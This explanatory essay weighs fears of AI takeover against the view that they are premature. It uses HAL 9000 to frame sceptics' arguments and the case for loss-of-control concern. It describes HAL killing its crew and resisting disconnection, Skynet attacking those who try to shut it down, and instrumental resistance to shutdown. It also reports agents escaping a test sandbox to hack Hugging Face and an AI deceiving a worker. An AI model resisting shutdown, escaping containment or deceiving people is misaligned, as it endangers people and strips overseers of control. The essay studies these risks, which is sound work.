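# Fears of an AI takeover and the near-term problems of present AI systems

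## What happens in 2001, and what the dispute is about

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. Many people know the idea from films, especially Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he co-wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In the film, a spaceship's computer kills four of the five people on board. Many AI researchers say that such fears are premature and that the AI systems already in use cause enough trouble. Others think that developers already struggle to control what they build. The disagreement affects which problems laboratories test for and which ones governments regulate.

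### HAL 9000 in the film

The computer HAL 9000 runs most of the systems of *Discovery One*, a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. HAL speaks in a calm voice, beats Poole at chess and calls the computers in its series "foolproof and incapable of error".

The trouble begins when HAL reports that a control device in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman goes out in a pod to fetch the device and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail so that they can find the cause. Mission Control then radios that a twin 9000 computer on Earth disagrees with HAL, and that HAL must have made a mistake. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if it proves to be wrong, but HAL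 reads their lips.

When Poole goes outside to replace the device, HAL takes control of his pod and attacks him with it, and he tumbles away with a severed air line. Bowman sets out in another pod to recover him. While he is gone, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating scientists. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, saying the mission is "too important" to let him endanger it. Bowman, who has left his helmet behind, opens an emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's door and lets the escaping air throw him into the ship. He goes to HAL's processor core and disconnects its memory piece by piece while HAL pleads with him to stop. HAL's mind gradually fails, and it ends by singing "Daisy Bell". A recorded briefing then plays, revealing that the crew's real task, which HAL had known all along but Bowman and Poole had not, was to investigate a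 radio signal from an alien monolith on the Moon.

The finished film gives no clear reason for HAL's behaviour. Clarke gave one in his novel of the same name, published two months after the premiere. HAL cannot reconcile its general duty to report accurately with a specific order to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. It reasons that if the crew were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, works out what went wrong. He had built HAL for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", and a senior space official, Heywood Floyd, had then ordered it to keep the monolith secret. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) traces the idea to before either book, pointing to an early screenplay by Kubrick and Clarke in which Mission Control blames a conflict between HAL's "truth programming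 and the instructions to lie".

On Clarke's account, nobody built HAL to do harm. People gave it two orders that it could not obey together, and enough control over the ship to settle the conflict by killing. The film also shows a more ordinary failure, in which HAL makes a mistake about a piece of equipment and then stands by it with complete confidence.

### What the films assume

Before 1968, film robots mostly followed someone else's orders. In Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, the critic Bob Mondello recalls how much HAL, a quiet machine with its own plans, shocked audiences. Later films gave computers larger aims. The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) wants to take over the world, and Skynet, the American military network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors.

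The fears people take from such films usually combine five assumptions: the machine turns on people suddenly, its mind is alien to ours, it is conscious or malicious, there is only one of it, and it has physical power over people. Some stories depend on more of these assumptions than others. People often compare an AI takeover to an alien invasion, which is a useful third case.

| Assumption | HAL | Skynet | Alien invasion |
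|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden turn | Only in part: a false fault report and a refusal to admit it precede the first killing | Yes: it becomes self-aware 25 days after going online and attacks when people try to shut it down | Not necessarily: invaders could announce themselves |
| Alien mind | No: its aims come from its human operators | In part: people built it, but the aim of exterminating them is its own | Yes |
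| Consciousness or malice | It seems conscious, but Clarke's explanation requires neither | Both | Consciousness, usually; indifference could replace malice |
| Single machine | Yes, though a twin on Earth catches its error | Yes | No |
| Physical power | Yes: doors, pods and air supply | Yes: nuclear weapons, then armed robots | Yes |

The only assumption common to all three is that the AI has physical power. People gave HAL and Skynet this power in advance, and both start killing when people move to switch them off.

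Researchers who take the risk of a takeover seriously assume much less than the films do. Stuart Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* explains why a machine might resist being switched off without any wish to live. It will fail to achieve its objective if someone turns it off, so staying on becomes a step towards that objective. Such a step is usually called an instrumental goal, meaning something worth seeking because it helps with almost any other aim. HAL's remark about the importance of the mission fits this reasoning quite well. The machine wouldn't need a body either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI. The list includes deception, persuasion and the ability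 of a system to copy itself, but not hatred, consciousness or robot arms.

Russell has used the alien comparison himself, but more narrowly, to illustrate how people respond to advance notice. In the version from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Will Henshall retells in a profile for *Time*, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply. The comparison describes the threat itself poorly, because invaders would have formed their purposes without us, whereas people choose how to train an AI system, what to connect it to and whether to release it.

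### The terms of the dispute

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. HAL is an agent, unlike a program that answers one question and stops. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Rojas gives the example of a passenger who asks a machine to reach the airport as quickly as possible and assumes it will not steal a car or drive through a playground. HAL's case is slightly different because its instructions were clear enough but contradicted each other.

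A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. HAL falls short of this, because a single astronaut outwits it.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ on the threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, requires that the systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". HAL meets the European definition when it refuses to open the door. Bowman does regain control of the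 ship, so HAL meets the stricter definition only if four deaths count as "extremely costly".

Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, and milder cases need not lead to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Uuk and colleagues describe "passive" loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In the "active" kind, AI systems work around or oppose human oversight. HAL is an example of the active kind, but no famous film villain represents the passive kind.

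Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover could cause either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control would not always end in extinction. Humanity might survive but have no influence. Present harms are the damage that AI systems, or people using them, already cause.

### How "premature" became a standard reply

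The best-documented early version of the reply comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up in 2008. AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The panel's remit included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

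Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that panelists were sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One group of panelists proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. Other groups discussed privacy, the use of AI in malicious software, and legal liability for machines' decisions. The chairs contrasted AI with the fast-moving biology of 1975 and remarked that AI scientists found the pace of progress in their field somewhat disappointing. Even so, panelists saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

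The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that the researchers agreed "we are a long way from Hal". It said they were worried about disappearing jobs, robots that kill without a human decision, and criminals who might use synthetic speech to impersonate other people. About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By then, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

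Andrew Ng, who had been on the panel, was not persuaded. In early 2015, when he gave the interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in some hundreds of years, and overpopulation might then become a pressing problem, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He saw no realistic path from the software of the day to a machine that turned on people, and thought human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms. As evidence he cited machine translation programs, which had been given nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He worried more about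 AI's effect on jobs.

Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to committees studying the question, but said of joining one, "I don't want to be on it".

These remarks show where the reply came from, but they were based on what AI could do in 2009, 2015 and 2016. Anyone who calls takeover fears premature today has to make the case again, based on present systems.

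### Three views and two claims about time

Most of the current argument is among three views. Some people think takeover fears are premature because no clear path leads from present AI to a machine able to seize power, so preparing for one now is largely guesswork. Others think loss of control is already a practical concern, including some people at the AI laboratories that now issue warnings about it. They argue that agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions today, and that there must be reliable ways to restrain agents before much more capable ones exist. A third group puts present harms first, arguing that AI is already hurting identifiable people, who have the first claim on attention, money and law.

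A person can hold more than one of these views. Ng combined the first with a good part of the third.

Much of the confusion between the camps comes from treating the forecast "This will not happen soon" and the advice "Nobody should work on this now" as a single claim. The advice does not follow from the forecast alone. Russell replied to Ng that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If a danger is 50 years away and the remedy takes 40 years to develop, work must begin within ten years, and if nobody knows how long the remedy will take, waiting is risky. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, no government would wait until 2068 to begin work. The Asilomar panel had in effect already separated the forecast from the advice, since it thought large-scale loss of control unlikely but still supported research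 on verifying machine behaviour.

Starting early has risks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Ng also said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, and the asteroid example does not address this. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path decades ahead, whereas a researcher in 2015 had no dangerous AI to examine and could easily have prepared for the wrong machine. That was a serious reason to do something else, but it holds only while there is nothing useful to study. Researchers have since begun to place working AI systems in situations much like HAL's and record what they do.

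## The view that fears of an AI takeover are premature

When Andrew Ng dismissed fears of killer robots in 2015, he could point to translation software that was plainly worse than a human translator. Sceptics now have to make their case about systems that prove famous theorems and break into computer networks. Most accept that AI is powerful but doubt that it is on course to take power from people. They have at least five separate reasons, so rebutting one often does not rebut the others.

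Many of them have in mind *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes its "race" ending. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers seem to have solved misalignment, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

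Warnings of this kind reached a wide audience in September 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading laboratory, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War dismissed concerns about AI escaping human control. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, recounts that Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

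### Present systems lack what a takeover needs

Yann LeCun, the best-known proponent of this argument, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. He argues that a machine could not take power over people unless it could understand the physical world, predict the effects of its actions and plan accordingly. In his view, today's large language models lack that understanding because they learn largely by predicting the next word in human writing. He also argues that progress comes gradually, in many separate fields, so no machine will suddenly acquire everything it needs.

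In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover mere science fiction and said present AI was not clever enough to control humanity, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Outside mathematics and software, he said, it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. His main evidence, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, is that AI can prove theorems and pass professional examinations, but robots still struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. To overcome this limitation, he proposes a "world model", a system that predicts how its surroundings will change if it takes a particular action. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he regards language models as a dead end.

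In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people who see a machine perform a task mistakenly credit it with the general competence a person would need to perform it. This makes gaps in the machine's abilities easy to miss. Almost anyone who can prove a hard theorem can also load a dishwasher, but a machine that can prove the theorem may not be able to.

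Some of what sceptics used to say about AI's capabilities is out of date. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, which treats self-driving cars as still to come, found "no hint as yet" of the general intelligence that people have. That no longer fairly describes models that write software, pass examinations in many professions and do original mathematics, though their abilities are uneven. Forecasters with excellent records also underestimated AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. LeCun now makes an exception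 for mathematics and software, a concession that would have been surprising a few years ago.

LeCun's claim about household robots still stands, as does his wider claim that AI handles the physical world far less reliably than it handles symbols. But a takeover might not require physical skills. Williams notes that in 2026 alone AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, so a system that cannot clear a table may still be able to break into a bank's computers. LeCun would also have to show that skill with computers cannot be turned into power over people, and failure at chores does not show that.

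LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. In Seoul, LeCun accepted that users can trick present models into ignoring their safety rules and that fine-tuning (further training to adjust behaviour) cannot fully constrain them. He wants future systems to check each planned action against safety constraints before carrying it out. He admits this will be hard to build but considers it an ordinary engineering problem.

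That diagnosis is reasonable but not very reassuring. If a leading laboratory cannot build a secure container for today's agents, someone still has to learn how before the agents improve. LeCun's company is also trying to build machines that can predict the physical world and plan within it. If it succeeds, it will remove the limitation that his argument relies on, and safety will depend on constraints that engineers have yet to perfect.

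### People read human drives into machines

Even a machine with every skill it needed would need a reason to use those skills against people. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the science writer Amanda Gefter argues that the reasons come from people. She begins with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television about a model that tricked a human worker, and she calls the story "wildly misleading". A post by Merja Polvinen (2026) quotes Gefter's conclusion that today's systems "show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires", or a will to survive.

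As Polvinen notes, Gefter draws on the work of Ezequiel Di Paolo and on enactivism, a theory that ties the mind to the activity of a living body. Enactivists begin with the fact that an organism must constantly produce and repair itself or die. Because its existence is at stake, some things are good for it and others bad, and this is why it wants things. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself, since its files stay the same whether or not anyone runs them. When it generates text saying it wants to live, it is continuing a theme from the human writing it was trained on, and readers imagine the desire.

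Several other critics blame stories for the fears. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, objects to people in the AI industry reading fiction such as *2001* literally. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, and concludes that such examples mostly reveal human intuitions and fears. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for the story of extinction. Sceptics disagree about whether such stories help the industry. Gefter describes them as "marketing copy", while LeCun told Forlini that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

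*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI frighten us"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives this argument a longer history. It responds to an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described AI as something grown more than designed and called for a voluntary slowdown. The commentary finds the same plot in the medieval legend of the golem (a clay figure brought to life), *Frankenstein*, *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* and the story of Skynet. In each, a maker controls his creation at first, passes a point of no return and can end the danger only through destruction. The commentary traces this plot to a religious sequence of creation, fall, judgement and redemption.

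The commentary contrasts these with a story from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic. A craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a puppet that sings and dances. The puppet makes eyes at the king's concubines, and the furious king wants to kill its maker. Yan Shi takes the puppet apart and shows him that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The commentary draws the moral that people should open a frightening machine and look inside.

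The story works because we can explain the puppet by its parts. With AI, the commentary concedes that researchers do not understand the representations a model forms internally, but it argues that people can control something they cannot explain. People choose the data, the training method and when to release the model, and nobody takes our inability to predict a financial crisis as a sign that markets have escaped human control. But people do lose control of markets for a while during a crisis, at great cost, which is partly why they regulate banks.

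The Huxiu commentary also reflects a national interest, since it argues that a slowdown would freeze China in second place. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The history of a fear also cannot show that the fear is mistaken. City AM's article claims that in "all the myths and religions we know" creations are more or less well disposed towards their creators, while the Huxiu commentary finds the opposite in Western tradition. Neither set of stories is evidence about software.

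A better answer to Gefter does not depend on feelings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the same argument as Russell, that a capable system may protect itself and acquire resources as instrumental goals, whatever its final goal is. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, suggests a definition of "want" that fits this argument. A system wants something if its outward behaviour works towards it, and the useful question is how far the system will go to get it. On this definition, a chess program wants to win, although it does not care about winning.

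This reply also has weaknesses. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises the claim that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals. Arepo thinks the claim has always been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and that on the best available reading it predicts AI behaviour poorly. The claim assumes that an AI optimises, meaning it searches for the course of action that best achieves some goal. A language model might instead follow habits from its training, put little effort into a task or stop when told to.

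Gefter has a strong argument against attributing malice or fear of death to present systems. Experiments are still needed to determine whether these systems act as if they wanted to stay switched on, because a theory of life cannot settle that question.

### Physical limits and chances to intervene

The AI in *AI 2027* fills the prairies with factories before it kills anyone, and something has to build and supply them. In their July 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could wipe people out.

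The essay begins with extinctions in nature, where superior intelligence is not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian period, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species eliminates another by competing for resources, by hunting or by altering the environment. The essay argues that AI does none of these. It does not compete with people for energy and chips, because people supply both. It cannot hunt anyone unless people give it weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

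A superintelligence would presumably try to preserve people because it would see that it needed them, as people need plants for oxygen. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, cable laying and the logistics that connect them were fully automated. That would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could stop and reconsider. The essay says robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and LeCun's remark about chores suggests this was still true in October 2026.

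In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) lists more specific obstacles. Biological weapons are hard to make in practice. Launching a nuclear missile requires several people to authenticate the order, and even Russia's "dead hand" system reportedly needs a person to activate it. Banks keep offline backups, so an attack on their live records would not erase everything.

People do sometimes use the checkpoints. The Huxiu commentary reports that public opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, and that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and land. Their success shows that AI's physical expansion still needs local consent, but it is not much evidence that anyone would intervene over a less visible danger.

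Swoboda and colleagues restate the reasoning as a formal argument, which can be put as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the economy fully and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as the chance to shut it down.
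3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

On this view, people can prevent the threat by making good decisions. In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker grants that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that no one can tamper with, and advises, "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

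Swoboda and colleagues consider the later checkpoints weak because a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into facilities it had no access to, copy itself to many places and embed itself so deeply in power grids that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. This reply seems too easy, since it assumes the machine has whatever ability it needs to overcome each obstacle. Sharp complains that such fears assume people will be "completely powerless to intervene". But the fear is about a superintelligence, so a defence that works only against a less capable machine does not answer it.

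The decision whether to build a dangerous system comes earlier, when people are still in charge, so it ought to be the best checkpoint. But developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and then agree not to build the system. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. New abilities have emerged in AI models unexpectedly, and methods for explaining how models work can produce plausible but misleading accounts. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in an open letter in 2023. Under the third premise, people will have an opportunity to intervene, but the argument holds only if they also take it.

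The essay's reasoning has another gap. Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. People depend on plants for oxygen and still decide where plants grow. The essay therefore makes a better case against early extinction than against a takeover, in which AI systems could control human affairs while people kept maintaining the power stations.

Richards and colleagues also compare the priority that some people give to extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. If a risk's importance is its probability multiplied by its cost, an infinite cost outweighs everything else however small the probability:

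*p* × ∞ = ∞ for every *p* greater than 0.

Richards and colleagues point out that societies do not plan around very unlikely disasters, and that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes. Russell's asteroid has a known date of arrival, so the two comparisons assume different probabilities. The objection to Pascal applies to anyone who relies on a tiny chance of an infinite loss, but not to Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who in September 2026 put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. To answer Hubinger, a sceptic has to show that his estimate is far too high. Richards and colleagues do not want all research on extinction risk to stop, and mainly object to making extinction a global priority ahead of harms that AI already causes.

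### Powerful technology spreads slowly

A sceptic can expect AI to become extremely capable and still doubt that it will change the world overnight. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

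The argument depends on separating four stages that people often conflate. A set of slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Eventually people and organisations adapt, perhaps by expecting software that fits each user's needs exactly. The first stage can move very quickly, but the later ones take longer because people have to learn new skills, change how they work and rewrite rules. If AI gains influence mainly through such use, its influence will also grow slowly, over decades for the largest changes, and people will have time to notice and correct mistakes.

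An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly illustrates the lag in adoption with OpenAI's own figures, which show that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using the more capable reasoning models on any given day. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022, including translation and customer support, from end to end without supervision.

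Unlike LeCun's argument, the view of AI as normal technology does not require AI to be weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who adopted this view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the argument. They also say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

The approach to safety in *AI as Normal Technology* follows from the same view. The essay distinguishes intelligence from power, because people owe their power largely to their tools, and AI gives them better ones. It lists many ways to control a system besides giving it the right values: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", or giving a program only the access its task requires. HAL's operators ignored that last rule when they put the doors, the pods and the life support under a single computer. The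 essay recommends that governments make society more resilient instead of confining advanced AI to a few trusted hands, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay owes its popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. Thompson, who admires it, describes a more substantial objection. AI systems may come to do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Narayanan expects even this to follow the usual pattern. Yet the companies that build AI are also among its quickest adopters, and they do not have to wait for hospitals or courts to reorganise before they use a new model in their own research. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that AI itself probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration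 in Anthropic's models. A very capable system could therefore appear in a laboratory while most of the economy was still learning to use its predecessors. It would then matter whether that system could do serious harm before anyone had deliberately given it a role.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would spread by breaking into computers, so it would not need customers. Sharp answers that Amodei has a history of alarm, and that in 2019 he and colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. That history is a good reason to treat his dates with caution, but it does not show that a swarm could not spread this way.

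Slow adoption also does not rule out the passive kind of loss of control. Institutions could hand over their decisions over 20 years and still be unable to take them back. The essay's advice about audits and resilience would help if institutions acted on it as they adopted the technology.

### The danger is people using AI against people

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist at VentureBeat, accepts that advanced AI may be very dangerous but expects the danger to come from its users. He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence, so it would not deliberately exterminate us. If one did threaten us, he says, we would have many tools for fighting back, including similarly powerful AI systems on our side. But people have always been willing to hurt one another, so Franzen worries much more about those who train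 AI for destructive missions or use it to oppress others. He agrees with Trump about extinction but says the Trump administration has supplied the clearest evidence of the real danger.

The claim about human malice hardly needs defending, but the claim about intelligence does, because knowing what people value differs from sharing it. A skilled fraudster understands a victim's hopes very well. Bostrom's paperclip machine might likewise understand perfectly that people want to live and still ignore this in its plans. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, shares Franzen's intuition and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. They may prove right about systems that learn from human writing, but neither explains why greater intelligence should guarantee concern for human values.

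Franzen's second line of defence is more practical. LeCun also expects AI to favour the defenders of computer networks in the long run, since they usually have more resources than attackers and can share information openly. A world with many competing systems would be safer in this respect than one with a single dominant machine. The plan still requires people to know which systems share their aims. If developers cannot tell whether a powerful AI does, it is doubtful that a second AI they are equally unsure about would protect them, and the two might have the same fault if their training was similar.

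Swoboda and colleagues examine a closely related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice, and that because societies already have good reasons to reduce those failings, they have little need to do much work on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks come from ordinary human weakness, but they object that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Separate research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. A defender could call their failure to coordinate another human failing, but then every accident with any technology would count as human frailty, and the premise would no longer help anyone decide what to work on.

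They add that people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For instance, a laboratory that wants to guard against carelessness has to know what a careless decision about an advanced agent would look like.

Misuse and takeover can also be parts of the same event. A criminal might instruct an agent to copy itself and avoid being shut down, and then lose control of it. A government that used AI to entrench its power might give the system so much authority that later governments could not take it back. Clarke's HAL kills because of orders people gave it. Franzen sees great value in international political agreements and industry cooperation on the safety of advanced AI, so in practice he disagrees less with those who warn of a takeover than his title suggests.

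### Which arguments depend on the date

Only some of these arguments are about timing and suggest that fears of a takeover are premature. Others, if correct, would make those fears mistaken at any time. The argument about physical limits and checkpoints includes both kinds of reasoning.

| Claim | Would it hold at any date? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems lack the necessary abilities | No | Machines that plan and act reliably in the physical world, or proof that digital skills are enough |
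| Machines have no drives of their own | Yes, if wanting requires a living body | Systems that persistently resist correction, whatever they feel |
| AI depends on human labour | No | Automation of mining, power, chipmaking and transport |
| People can decline to build a dangerous system | Yes, if they recognise it in time | Competition between companies or states, or dangers that tests miss |
| Technology spreads slowly | No | Rapid self-improvement inside laboratories, or agents that spread without permission |
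| People are the main danger | Yes, as a claim about human malice | Serious harm from an AI that no one told to cause it |

The claims in the table that do not depend on timing are insufficient on their own, because a machine without desires may still behave dangerously, people may decline to use a checkpoint, and human malice does not rule out other causes of harm. The arguments about timing are better supported, especially those about robotics and the pace of adoption, but the evidence can change, as it already has for mathematics and software.

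Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments dispute the speed and scale of the coming changes but not their direction. AI might automate AI research more slowly than enthusiasts expect, and the resulting systems might be less powerful and more uneven. He finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows conclusive, and says the possibility that the other side is right "should weigh heavily on collective decision making".

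## The view that losing control of AI is already a practical concern

People who hold this view do not all expect an AI takeover, and some think one unlikely. They agree that developers cannot yet count on keeping control of the agents they are building, and that learning how to do so is urgent. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers are building agents that will be more capable than people at many kinds of work.
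2. Training does not reliably fix what those agents pursue.
3. Many different goals give an agent reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources.
4. People may fail to notice or correct a dangerous agent in time.

If all four premises are true, people could lose control of a system that nobody meant to be hostile. The argument requires neither malice nor consciousness, so every premise could hold even if Gefter is right that machines do not want things the way living things do. The conclusion is only that loss of control could happen. How likely it is depends on how well supported each premise is.

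### Agents more capable than people

Russell argues for starting early on the problem of controlling AI by imagining an email from a superior alien civilisation. The email gives a rough date of arrival but doesn't reveal the aliens' intentions, which might be friendly. Russell expects most readers to feel that humanity should start preparing anyway, because something more capable than people is on its way. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since the aliens have announced their visit, whereas the arrival of superior AI is a forecast that a sceptic can reject.

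Some of the people building AI now make the same forecast but expect it to come true much sooner. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at once. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in one country around 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as humans. He suggests that a national security adviser would want to know what that country intended. Amodei thinks powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but accepts that it could take considerably longer.

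Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI does not have to exceed every human ability to become very dangerous; "it just needs to surpass enough of them". He expects agents to gain access to all but the most secure computer systems, and so to affect much of the world without a body. Amodei adds that people often act on behalf of others they have never met, so an AI might get physical work done by paying or persuading someone. This is a reasonable answer to LeCun's point about household chores, but it does not show that an AI would keep the power it gained through computers once people began to resist.

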